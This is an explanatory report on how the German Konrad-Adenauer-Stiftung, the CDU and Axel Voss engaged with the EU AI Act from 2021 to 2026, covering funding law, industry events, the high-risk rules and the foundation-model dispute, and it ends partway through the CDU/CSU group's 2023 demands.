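# The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the EU AI Act: publications, events and positions, 2021 to 2026

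## What the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is and what the AI Act regulates

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) is a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the party of Chancellor Friedrich Merz. It runs political education courses, publishes policy papers, awards scholarships and has offices around the world, including one in Brussels. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. KAS has published on the Act and brought politicians, officials and companies together to discuss it. A CDU politician helped negotiate the text in the European Parliament. The foundation and the party are separate organisations, as German law requires, so the position of one on the Act is not necessarily that of the other.

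### A foundation and its party

KAS grew out of a Christian Democratic educational society that dates from 1955, and it has carried the name of the first federal chancellor since 1964. In its *About Us*, the foundation calls itself politically affiliated with the CDU but "financially and organisationally independent". Although *Stiftung* means "foundation", KAS is legally an association, according to *Konrad Adenauer Foundation*, a short profile by the Berlin research institute IEP. As an association, it has members, who elect its leaders.

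The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gets nearly all of its money from public funds, which by its own account made up 99% of its 2017 budget. Most of that public money was tied to particular projects, such as international cooperation and scholarships. General grants made up about a fifth of the budget and paid for conferences, research and publications, among other things. Tax law forbids the foundation to give any of its funds to a political party.

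For decades parliament divided the money among the foundations through the annual budget, without a separate law. The Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party whose own foundation received nothing, challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court and won in February 2023. The court's reasoning, set out in *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023), also helps in interpreting KAS's work. The court saw a "special closeness" between a party and its foundation even when they keep the required separation. This closeness rests on the party's formal recognition of the foundation, overlapping personnel and shared convictions. According to the court, a foundation may choose its own subjects, but its approach reflects the values it shares with the party, and its education work is an "important amplifier" of the party's ideas. The court put federal funding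 for all the foundations at about €660 million in 2019.

Parliament responded within the year. According to DSi's *Sparpotenziale bei der Finanzierung parteinaher Stiftungen* (2023), a paper from the research institute of the German taxpayers' association, the governing parties introduced a bill together with the CDU/CSU group, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party. The resulting law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (2023), lets each party recognise one foundation and names KAS as the CDU's. To qualify for funding, a foundation must give assurance that it actively supports the free democratic order, and its party must have entered the Bundestag with enough members to form a parliamentary group for at least three consecutive terms. A foundation's share of most of the money depends on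 its party's average result over the last four federal elections. The law also requires foundations to be independent of their parties in law and in fact, keep a proper distance from them, publish an annual report and name anyone who donates more than €10,000 in a year. KAS's income therefore depends partly on the CDU's election results, but the CDU has no right to instruct it.

The foundation's leadership overlaps with the CDU's. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former CDU leader and defence minister, has chaired the foundation since 1 January 2026. She succeeded Norbert Lammert, a former president of the Bundestag, according to the foundation's announcement, *General meeting elects Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer as chair of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation*. Mark Speich, previously a state secretary in North Rhine-Westphalia, has been secretary general since 2025. In March 2026 the foundation's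 *Board of Directors* included Merz, the CDU's secretary general Carsten Linnemann and the CDU/CSU parliamentary leader Jens Spahn. Hildegard Müller, president of the German car industry's association, and Tanja Gönner of the Federation of German Industries also sit on the board.

But the party leader does not always get his way there. According to osna.fm's *Former Defense Minister Kramp‑Karrenbauer Declares She's Good With Merz*, Merz had backed Günter Krings, a deputy leader of the parliamentary group, for the chair, but Krings lost to Kramp-Karrenbauer in a secret ballot. In a commentary for the Berlin daily taz, Gunnar Hinck reminded surprised politicians that political foundations do not belong to parties.

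### Who works on AI

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) employs some 1,600 people by its own count, about 650 of them in Germany. Its most important unit for the AI Act is the European Office in Brussels. Beatrice Gorawantschy, a political scientist who has worked for the foundation since 1992, mostly in Asia, has headed the office since March 2024, according to KAS's *Dr. Beatrice Gorawantschy*. The office hosts "Think Digital!", a series of events with ZVEI, the German electro and digital industry association. KAS has been in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy, since 2017. LobbyFacts' *Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS)* lists the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff for such work in 2022.

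The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's subject specialists are based in Berlin. Its *Digitalisation* page lists Leonie Mader as adviser on artificial intelligence, Pencho Kuzev on data and competition policy, and Tobias Wangermann on digitalisation in general. An earlier AI adviser, Jason Chumtong, moved to Phnom Penh in June 2023 to run the Cambodia office, according to the foundation's *Jason Chumtong* page.

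KAS offices abroad also publish a good deal on AI, mostly about their own regions. For example, the Singapore office and the Institute of South Asian Studies published *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (Nachiappan, ed., 2026), a report with chapters on Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Such work shows how widely KAS follows AI, but it is weak evidence of the foundation's views on the AI Act.

### Digital rules and the social market economy

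The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) bases its economic thinking on the social market economy, the German post-war idea that markets should be free and competitive within rules that the state sets and enforces, combined with social protection. KAS calls this idea "still the right concept" for a world in upheaval.

KAS applies this idea to large internet platforms and asks for firm rules. Its *Data Policy and Competition Law* calls for restoring competition policy as a central pillar of the social market economy and for rigorously enforcing the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on dominant platforms and on online services. It argues that markets fail without an adequate regulatory framework and that the resulting dependencies harm democracy as well as the economy. In connection with its *European Data Summit*, a yearly conference since 2018, KAS similarly describes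 the growing strength of the largest digital companies as a challenge to "our social market economy".

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is more guarded on AI. It writes on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that regulation should "limit risks without stifling innovation" and build trust without restricting the technology too early. It does not think every application has to be fully explainable, but it holds that efficiency must not come at the expense of traceability where rights or government decisions are involved. An earlier version of the page also presented AI as essential to "a free and progressive society" and appealed to Christian democratic values.

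The AI Act also imposes stricter duties where the risk is greater, so KAS and the Act start from a similar principle. The social market economy is of little further help in predicting KAS's positions, because it can justify both strict duties for a dominant American platform and lighter ones for a German machine builder. More specific sources are needed to establish where KAS would draw the line in a particular article of the Act.

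### How to read the evidence

KAS does not pass resolutions on bills, so it has no equivalent of a party congress vote that critics could hold it to. Readers have to infer its position from its publications and events, some of which carry much more weight than others.

Texts by KAS staff count most as evidence of the foundation's position. If KAS publishes a paper on the Act by its AI adviser, the paper expresses at least the view of the person KAS employs for the subject, though the board may not share it.

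Descriptions of events come next: titles, invitations and short summaries. The choice of topic, partner and guests shows what the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) considers worth discussing, but invitations are also advertisements, and a co-host may have helped write them. In the foundation's event reports (*Veranstaltungsberichte*), the Brussels office describes a "Think Digital!" event of 19 February 2025 as "two high-level panels on the implementation of the AI Act". The description identifies the subject and the partner but doesn't give KAS's opinion of the Act. An invitation from November 2025 is more informative, because in it KAS declared that the time had come to "Cut and Simplify".

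Reports of what invited speakers said are the weakest evidence of KAS's own position, because a minister or manager at a KAS event speaks for a ministry or company. KAS's decision to invite them and report their words is some evidence that it sympathises with their views, but a foundation with a mandate for political education also invites people it disagrees with. The same caution applies to statements by board members. When Merz talks about the AI Act, he speaks as chancellor or party leader.

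KAS publications can be treated as staff texts only after their authorship has been checked. In the Singapore report, Andreas Klein, who directs KAS's political dialogue programme in Asia, wrote the foreword, and other authors wrote the country chapters. In *Rules that inspire?*, a paper on European digital law published by KAS, Kuntze, Bäumchen and Zins argue for incentives instead of "deterrent rules". The argument is primarily theirs, and KAS's decision to publish it suggests only that the foundation found it worth hearing.

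### The AI Act in outline

The Act governs the sale and use of AI systems in the EU by companies and public authorities. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, lists the Act's aims as a working single market, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and derives outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from its inputs. This definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

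The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the danger a use poses. The shares in the table are Kai Zenner's estimates for each risk level, from his slide presentation *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*. They give only an order of magnitude. Zenner has run the parliamentary office of the CDU politician Axel Voss since 2017.

| Risk level | What the Act does | Share of AI systems |
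|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice (Article 5) | Probably under 1% |
| High | Allows the system if it meets set requirements (Articles 9 to 15) | 5% to 15% |
| Limited | Requires transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine (Article 50) | No figure |
| Minimal or none | Imposes no restrictions; companies may adopt voluntary codes | The vast majority |

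Most debate about the Act concerns the high-risk level, for which a system can qualify in two ways. One is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of how it affects people, whatever device it runs on. The law exempts some systems in these areas if they pose no significant risk.

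The other route to high-risk status is through product law. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A self-learning component that stops a press when a worker's hand comes too close could fall under this rule. This route matters most for industrial AI, meaning AI used in manufacturing or built into products.

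The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs, supply instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also show, before the sale, that the system meets these requirements. Zenner points out that the provider may do this assessment itself for most high-risk systems, and that it is presumed to have complied if it follows official technical standards. Anyone who uses the system professionally is a deployer and has fewer duties. In Zenner's example, the software company SAP, as provider, sells a recruitment system to the city of Hamburg, the deployer, and a rejected applicant can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation. Negotiators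 later added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

The AI Act is structured as product safety law, like the rules that require a CE mark on toys and radios. Zenner sees a difficulty in that model, because the Act also protects fundamental rights, and the people who write technical standards have little experience with those. Another difficulty is overlap with sector law. The German Bundestag's researchers explain that the Act does not replace such law, so a medical device that contains AI has to satisfy both the medical devices regulation and the AI Act. Zenner dates the first warnings about such overlaps to the summer of 2021, a few months after the proposal.

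The Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, and an expert group published non-binding ethics guidelines in April 2019. Ursula von der Leyen, a CDU politician, then promised legislation in her programme as incoming Commission president. The Commission published a White Paper with policy options on 19 February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each worked out a position and then negotiated the final text with the Commission in talks known as trilogue. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages. The timetable was later disputed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act and delay parts of it.

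### The CDU, the EPP and Axel Voss

The CDU belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and its members of the European Parliament sit in the EPP group. One of them, Axel Voss, was a shadow rapporteur for the AI Act. A shadow rapporteur negotiates a law for a political group other than the lead negotiator's. The two lead negotiators came from the Social Democrats and the liberals, so Voss's task was to get as much of the EPP's position as he could into the text through negotiations they led. His statements on the Act are therefore evidence of the EPP group's position, and often of the CDU's.

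They are weaker evidence about KAS, although the ties are close. David McAllister, a vice-president of the EPP, sits on the foundation's board, and Hans-Gert Pöttering, a former president of the European Parliament, represents KAS in European affairs. Zenner discussed the AI Act in an interview at the European Data Summit in 2024. Voss was patron of the "Think Digital!" event in February 2025, but he was not listed as a board member in March 2026, and he speaks at KAS events as a politician and a guest.

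## 2021 and 2022: the proposal and the case of industrial AI

In November 2020, months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Jason Chumtong, then KAS's adviser on AI, and Axel Voss answered the same four questions about future EU rules for the German debate portal Meinungsbarometer.info. The questions covered ethical standards, liability, a public register or inspection body for AI, and Europe's chances against American and Chinese companies. The interviews were part of the portal's debate *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021), which ran until 7 January 2021.

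Voss, who had just steered a report on liability through the European Parliament, wanted to start with that subject. Under the report's proposals, the operator of a high-risk AI system would pay for any damage the system caused, even without being at fault. Voss also wanted people to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and supervision to protect fundamental rights. But he considered a register or an inspection body unnecessary for the time being, because he didn't want to increase the administrative burden. He warned that Europe would become a "data colony" of the United States or China if it failed to stay competitive.

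Chumtong saw no need for new ethical standards. He gave the example of software that sorts job applicants, which people fear will discriminate. Equal treatment is already an accepted standard elsewhere, he argued, so lawmakers should make sure that such software meets it too. He was more open to a register than Voss was. Amsterdam and Helsinki had just introduced registers, and he saw little reason not to try something similar in Germany if those trials produced transparency and trust. He also pointed out that the TÜV model of technical inspection had worked well for cars.

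Chumtong's colleague Sebastian Weise, KAS's innovation expert, addressed the liability question. He welcomed EU rules to close gaps in liability, but wanted them in existing liability law rather than in a special law for AI. He also warned that too many risk classes and bureaucratic hurdles would burden small and young companies. Voss agreed that the existing framework had worked well, but he wanted a new strict liability for one class of AI systems. On that point he was closer to Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, than to Weise.

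### A study and its presentation

On 26 January 2021 KAS published *Analyse aktueller globaler Entwicklungen im Bereich KI mit einem Fokus auf Europa*, a study of Europe's position in AI by two outside authors, Groth and Straube of the consultancy Cambrian. They described the Commission's 2020 White Paper as a clear strategic step and suggested discussing finer risk categories, as long as these did not make AI needlessly difficult for smaller companies. They also reported a growing view that the EU should regulate AI by risk instead of too generally, and a dispute over whether rules should apply to a technology, a use or an industry. Aviation was their example of the industry approach, since the EU's aviation safety agency was already working on its own rules for AI.

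Groth and Straube's example of what could go wrong was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They wrote that it had become a worldwide reference point but left small companies unsure of what they could do with data, and that some start-ups had moved the training of their AI systems abroad. They still did not want less oversight across the board. They recommended a "KI-TÜV", a certificate for ethical AI comparable to the label on organic food, and suggested a testing authority modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

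KAS staff members Weise and Chumtong wrote a short summary of the study in *AI and Europe*. They kept the criticism that European law sets global standards but "partly inhibits innovation" and called for further development of the GDPR, but left out the certificate. Their selection is better evidence of the foundation's thinking than the study itself, though they were summarising other people's findings.

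KAS presented the study at an online seminar, probably in early 2021, around the time of publication. *Shaping the Future of AI* lists among the speakers Voss, Chumtong, Werner Stengg from the cabinet of Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager, and the study's two authors. The announcement was about Europe's ability to innovate and hardly mentioned the coming law.

### Two events with ZVEI

After the Commission published its proposal, KAS held the first "Think Digital!" event on the AI Act online in 2021 with the industry association ZVEI. The event was titled "Paving the way for industrial artificial intelligence?" The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI Proposal* (2021) lists the speakers as Lucilla Sioli, a director at the Commission; Voss; and Kathrin Watson, head of Bosch's EU affairs office.

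The second event, on 28 April 2022, lasted an hour and addressed how to balance the risks and benefits of industrial AI in a horizontal law, meaning one law for all sectors. Hardy Ostry, then director of KAS's European Office, opened it. Voss, Sabine Donauer of the chipmaker Infineon and Irina Orssich, who headed the Commission's AI policy unit, then had 35 minutes for discussion. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Think Digital! AI Act Status Update* (2022) also announced a discussion with the EU Council Presidency, but the list of speakers included no one from the Presidency. Neither event listed anyone from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation, although the organisers described the series as open to civil society.

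According to both announcements, which use almost the same words, the legislator should "carefully assess regulatory gaps when addressing AI as a technology in ...", because where AI is part of a product, its safety risks are "already limited by existing regulation and functional constraints". In other words, lawmakers should first find out what current law fails to cover and then regulate that.

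The three paragraphs of KAS's text also appear, word for word, in the programme for the 2022 event, ZVEI's *AI Act Status Update* (2022). ZVEI's *Comments on AI Proposal* (2021), the association's position paper of August 2021, makes the same argument more fully and names the Machinery Directive and the Medical Devices Regulation. ZVEI therefore probably supplied the wording, although it is unclear in what order the 2021 texts appeared. KAS published the argument twice under its own name, so it was at least willing to promote it.

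ZVEI wrote in its position paper that existing law already "covered" the risks, whereas the word in the invitations is "limited". The second claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the limits are enough.

The argument also applies only to AI systems classified as high-risk through product law, so it does not cover Chumtong's example of software that sorts job applicants. Neither announcement mentions fundamental rights.

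### The argument applied to a press

ZVEI was right that considerable regulation already covered the press whose self-learning component stops it when a hand comes too close. In 2021 the Machinery Directive of 2006 required the manufacturer to assess the risks, design the control system so that faults in hardware or software would not create danger, provide an emergency stop, and write a technical file and instructions. The directive had stricter checks for devices that detect people. An outside body had to examine them unless the manufacturer had fully followed harmonised standards, the technical norms that the EU recognises for this purpose.

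The AI proposal added several duties for the same component. Harta and Kullas (2021) went through them article by article in *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*, an analysis for the Freiburg think tank cep.

The first rule required developers to use data sets that were representative, free of errors and complete. The Machinery Directive had no such rule, since it was not written with machines that learn from examples in mind. If most of the training images show bare hands, a component with no broken parts might still miss a gloved hand, and a test would reveal this only if the tester thought of gloves. The data rule addresses the cause of this problem, so here the proposal filled a gap.

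"Functional constraints", by which ZVEI meant that a product can act only within its intended purpose, don't close that gap. The component in the press can only stop the machine or let it run, which rules out many kinds of harm. But letting it run at the wrong moment can cause the accident the component is there to prevent.

Harta and Kullas objected to the wording of the data rule because they considered it impossible to guarantee complete and error-free data. They gave the example of a system trained on a company's personnel records, which are never complete because the company keeps hiring. ZVEI (2023) made the same objection two years later, when it welcomed a change to the requirement.

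Another new requirement was that high-risk systems automatically log events while running. After an accident, the log could show whether the component had detected the hand. ZVEI objected that products with too little memory might become unusable in practice if they had to store large amounts of data. How strong this objection is depends on what the manufacturer has to record, since continuous camera images take up far more space than a note of every emergency stop.

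The proposal's human oversight requirement fits the press badly. It required that people be able to monitor a high-risk system, stop it and override its output. The press's emergency stop already let people stop it. Overriding the output makes sense for a program that rejects job applicants, but a press closes faster than a supervisor can react, and a worker who could overrule the safety stop would be less safe.

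The two laws also duplicated paperwork, since both required a risk assessment, technical documentation and instructions. The Commission had tried to limit this by having the same outside body check both the product and its AI, so the manufacturer would face one examination against two sets of requirements. For the press, the regulatory-gap argument is sound on paperwork and on stopping the machine, but it fails on data and probably on logging.

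### One law or many

The Commission could have closed the gap in machinery law by putting the data rule into the Machinery Regulation, the directive's successor, which it proposed on the same day as the AI Act. The case for a horizontal law is that learning systems go wrong in similar ways in a press, a lift or a medical device, so lawmakers can write the rule once instead of waiting for a dozen sector laws to come up for revision. A horizontal law also covers uses for which no product law exists.

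Harta and Kullas accepted part of this case. They thought strict duties for high-risk systems were appropriate and welcomed that foreign providers would have to meet them too. They also wanted independent bodies to check all high-risk systems, which would have been stricter than the proposal. But they rejected a law tied to one technology because it puts AI at a disadvantage against older methods. They asked why the EU should ban social scoring only when an AI system does it. The same question arises for the press, because the proposal would not require logs for a conventional light barrier that stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam, even if the barrier did the job less well than an AI system.

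Industry associations wanted the AI Act to follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product laws, in which the law sets the essential requirements and technical standards supply the details. They did not reject horizontal rules, and *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) noted that the framework is itself horizontal and a blueprint for many product laws. ZVEI's *All Electric Society* supported the risk-based approach in principle and the use of this template, but found the scope of the proposal very broad. The practical dispute was therefore about how many products the Act would cover and how closely it would match the rules they already followed. PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that machinery makers raised double regulation again in the talks on the Digital Omnibus.

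### How many systems, at what cost

Voss shared the concern about overlaps and extended it beyond products. In an undated list on his website, he warned that the AI Act would clash with existing and upcoming laws, including those on medical devices and online services. Companies might also have to do the same work twice, in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a risk assessment under the AI Act. He feared that more than 10% of all AI systems would fall under the Act and that compliance costs had been underestimated. He asked Parliament's research service for a new impact assessment to avoid "a second GDPR costs disaster".

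Voss's 10% can only refer to high-risk systems, since the Act's definition of AI covers far more than that. The figure is then consistent with the Commission's impact assessment, which expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

The disagreement over costs was more serious. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value.

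ZVEI (2024) later used a far higher figure, writing that a company with 50 employees would pay €300,000 on average to sell an AI product in its first year on the market. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, which the Commission itself had used for its impact assessment. Much of the difference probably comes from the quality management system that the proposal required of every provider of a high-risk system. Setting one up from nothing is expensive for a small company, while the Commission's lower figure is for a single AI system. A machine builder that already has a quality management system for its other products should end up well below €300,000. Voss therefore had good reason to question the Commission's estimate for start-ups, but less reason to question it for established industrial companies like those at the "Think Digital!" events.

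### The AIDA report and the CDU

On 3 May 2022, five days after the second of those events, Parliament adopted the final report of its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). Voss was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. The report passed by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to press releases collected by IEU Monitoring (2022). It made non-binding recommendations meant to inform the work on the AI Act.

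The report recommends that the EU should not always regulate AI as a technology, and that the degree of intervention should depend on the risk of the particular use. This resembles the argument in the KAS and ZVEI invitations. The large majority shows that the idea had support well beyond the centre-right, though not that the parties agreed on what followed from it. The Social Democrats also backed the report, but their negotiator Brando Benifei used the occasion to demand that AI must not turn Europe into a "surveillance society". Voss spoke of faster lawmaking, better access to data and a legal framework that leaves room for innovation.

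Voss is the main source for the CDU's view of the proposal in these years. The party led the federal government until December 2021 and then went into opposition, so it had no say in Germany's position in the Council for most of the negotiations. The CDU-led government had sent its comments on the White Paper in June 2020, long after the official deadline. Groth and Straube attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of balancing the promotion of AI against the regulation of its dangers.

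## 2023 and 2024: foundation models and the final text

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems largely by their intended use, so a program that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, so it has no single intended use. The model behind ChatGPT can rank applicants, write a poem or summarise a medical file, and its developer does not know in advance how a customer will use it.

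The member states had noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the French Council Presidency wanted duties for general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, and the Czech Presidency then wanted such AI to meet every high-risk requirement. Almost any large model could be used to rank applicants, so the condition excluded very little. But the Council's position of December 2022 left the details to a later Commission act, to follow an impact assessment and a consultation. The CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag could therefore say that this text largely kept generative AI out of the law.

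OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise. By February 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) were arguing in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the Act's risk-based approach was too limited. In May, Muller (2023) told a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee, in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, that the proposals in circulation ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it a special status.

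Suppose a start-up builds its applicant-ranking program on a model it rents from OpenAI. As the provider of a high-risk system, the start-up is responsible for data quality, accuracy and robustness, but OpenAI chose the training data and knows how it tested the model. If the law places duties only on the application, the start-up is responsible for something it cannot inspect. Placing them on the model would require OpenAI to assess the risks of uses it doesn't know about. Companies also raised this last objection against the final deal, according to slides from the German legal technology conference EDV-Gerichtstag (2023).

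### From Parliament's text to the December deal

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b brought the term "foundation model" into the text and imposed duties on the developers of all such models, whatever the risk category of the eventual use. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, test the model and document it for the companies that built on it. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Article 28b had no size threshold, so a small European laboratory would have had broadly the same duties as Google.

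In the autumn the Spanish Council Presidency proposed graduated rules, with stricter ones for "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed this. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) dates the break to 9 November, when members of a Council working group opposed any plans to regulate foundation models.

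In a joint paper later that month, Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as an alternative. Developers would have to publish model cards, which are short technical descriptions of a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, and the binding law would apply to uses of AI. The three governments did not want to fix untested rules for a fast-changing technology. They also had an industrial interest. At about this time, a KAS study counted only three companies in the EU that had developed large language models: Aleph Alpha in Germany, Mistral AI in France and Silo AI in Finland.

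A model card might tell the start-up some of what it needs, but the plan's weakness was that no authority could at first have fined OpenAI for leaving out the important part. By the end of November, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) were asking whether the dispute endangered the whole law, in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* France was still insisting on "regulated self-regulation" when the member states' ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* (2023).

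The last trilogue began on 6 December. A day later the negotiators were still talking and had put off their press conference several times, as the moderator of a Science Media Center (2023) briefing told his audience. They reached a deal in the night of 8 to 9 December. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and set two levels of duties, which took this form in the final Act:

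| Level | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | All models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Write technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a policy for respecting EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
| Models with systemic risk | The most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | All of the above; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against attack |

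Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Systemic risk means harm across the whole market or society, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that can spread to everything people build on the model. The subtitle of *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. A system is high-risk because of what it is used for or built into, while systemic risk depends on how capable and widespread the model is.

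The negotiators had no agreed way to measure capability, so they used computing power as a stand-in. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data). The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations, a twelfth of the threshold. Computing power is easy to check but does not directly measure what a model can do. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing such a risk or change the threshold.

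The Act kept part of the three governments' plan: developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The November paper proposed the code instead of legal duties, but the Act also imposes the duties, and the Commission can fine developers who ignore them. This makes a considerable difference to the start-up, which can now point to a legal duty when it asks for documentation. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) noted that the deal differed in some respects from what the German government had wanted.

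### What KAS published and staged

KAS contributed little to this dispute. Jason Chumtong, its AI adviser, left for Cambodia in June 2023, the month of Parliament's vote. The "Think Digital!" series with ZVEI also seems to have paused. The organisers had planned events throughout 2022, but the last known one before 2025 was in April 2022. Gorawantschy and Lenzner (2025) write in *Recap* that KAS and ZVEI "revived" the series in February 2025. If it did pause between those dates, the series had no events during the trilogue.

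The most substantial KAS text is Hübner's German study in *KI-Entwicklung im Systemwettbewerb* on Germany's chances in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. The imprint gives 2023, but Hübner discusses the December deal and last consulted some of his sources on 9 January 2024, so the study can hardly have appeared earlier. It is a staff text, since Hübner worked on AI in the foundation's analysis and consulting department.

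Most of the study concerns country rankings, language models, chips and quantum computers. Hübner thinks Germany is strong in basic research but weak at turning it into products, and he sees German-language data as a possible advantage for German developers. In a short chapter on regulation, he writes that the new rules require transparency and documentation for all foundation models, and stricter documentation and testing for those of "high risk". The negotiators used a slightly different category, but the final text was not yet public.

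Hübner also asks, without answering, where regulation should start if lawmakers approve of developing AI but want to forbid some of its uses. He says language models in particular raise this question, on which Parliament and the three governments had disagreed.

He is more definite about the Act as a whole. He writes that a single legal framework could make it easier for companies to enter other European markets, and he welcomes the planned sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under real conditions. But he fears that extensive checks and impact assessments could hold back innovation. He concludes that the deal rightly gives high priority to safe AI but takes too little account of competitiveness, and that small companies and start-ups cannot afford expensive reporting. He also thinks the remaining technical drafting might even reopen fundamental questions.

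Hübner does not say which reporting duties he means, or whether the two-level design, which spares small developers the heavier duties, eases his concern. KAS's undated English summary, *AI Development and Systemic Rivalry*, leaves out the Act and keeps only the demand for "competitive regulation".

In March 2024, the month of Parliament's final vote, KAS published *Political Prompt Engineering*, a guide to using generative AI in political work. It recommends apps, gives examples from political practice and has a chapter on data protection and copyright, but none on the AI Act.

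EUREL, a federation of electrical engineering associations, ran AI workshops for 40 students and young professionals at KAS's Brussels office on 5 September 2023. VDE, EUREL's German member, mentions KAS only as the owner of the rooms. One speaker was Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, who had once been a research associate in that office, according to TU Wien Informatics. The programme, EUREL's *European Future Technology Summit* (2023), lists his talk as "AI in the political Brussels Bubble".

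None of these texts and events contains a position of KAS on how the EU should regulate foundation models.

People close to the EPP discussed the Act in public while the Brussels series was paused. In early 2023 the Martens Centre, the EPP's own think tank, held a debate titled *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The software industry association BSA lists Voss among the speakers.

### The EPP, the CDU/CSU and industry

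As shadow rapporteur, Voss helped negotiate the Parliament text that contained Article 28b. The three governments' paper of November therefore conflicted with a mandate he had helped write. The mandate shows what he had to defend in the trilogue, but it is weaker evidence of what he would have chosen himself, since a shadow rapporteur also defends compromises.

The EPP broke with the majority over live facial recognition. Parliament's text banned it completely in public places. Before the June vote, the EPP group tabled amendments to let the police use it, with a judge's permission, to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects of serious crimes. The plenary rejected them. In December the member states obtained similar exceptions, so on this point the final Act is closer to the EPP's amendments than to Parliament's mandate. Hübner mentions exceptions for law enforcement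 without comment.

Three weeks after the June vote, the CDU/CSU group, then in opposition, put its demands to the Bundestag in *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion signed by Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt. The motion makes 17 detailed requests on the negotiations and the funding of AI, none of which concerns facial recognition. The group welcomed Parliament's move towards sector-specific rules, which it thought had greatly reduced the danger of double regulation, but it still saw an urgent need to improve the text.

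The group wanted documentation duties for foundation models to apply only to very large developers, which the law would list according to clear criteria. It modelled this on the Digital Services Act, which has extra rules for the largest online platforms. All other developers would have only the duties that apply to systems that are not high-risk. The group also wanted to delete the copyright duties because it thought they belonged in the EU's copyright directive.

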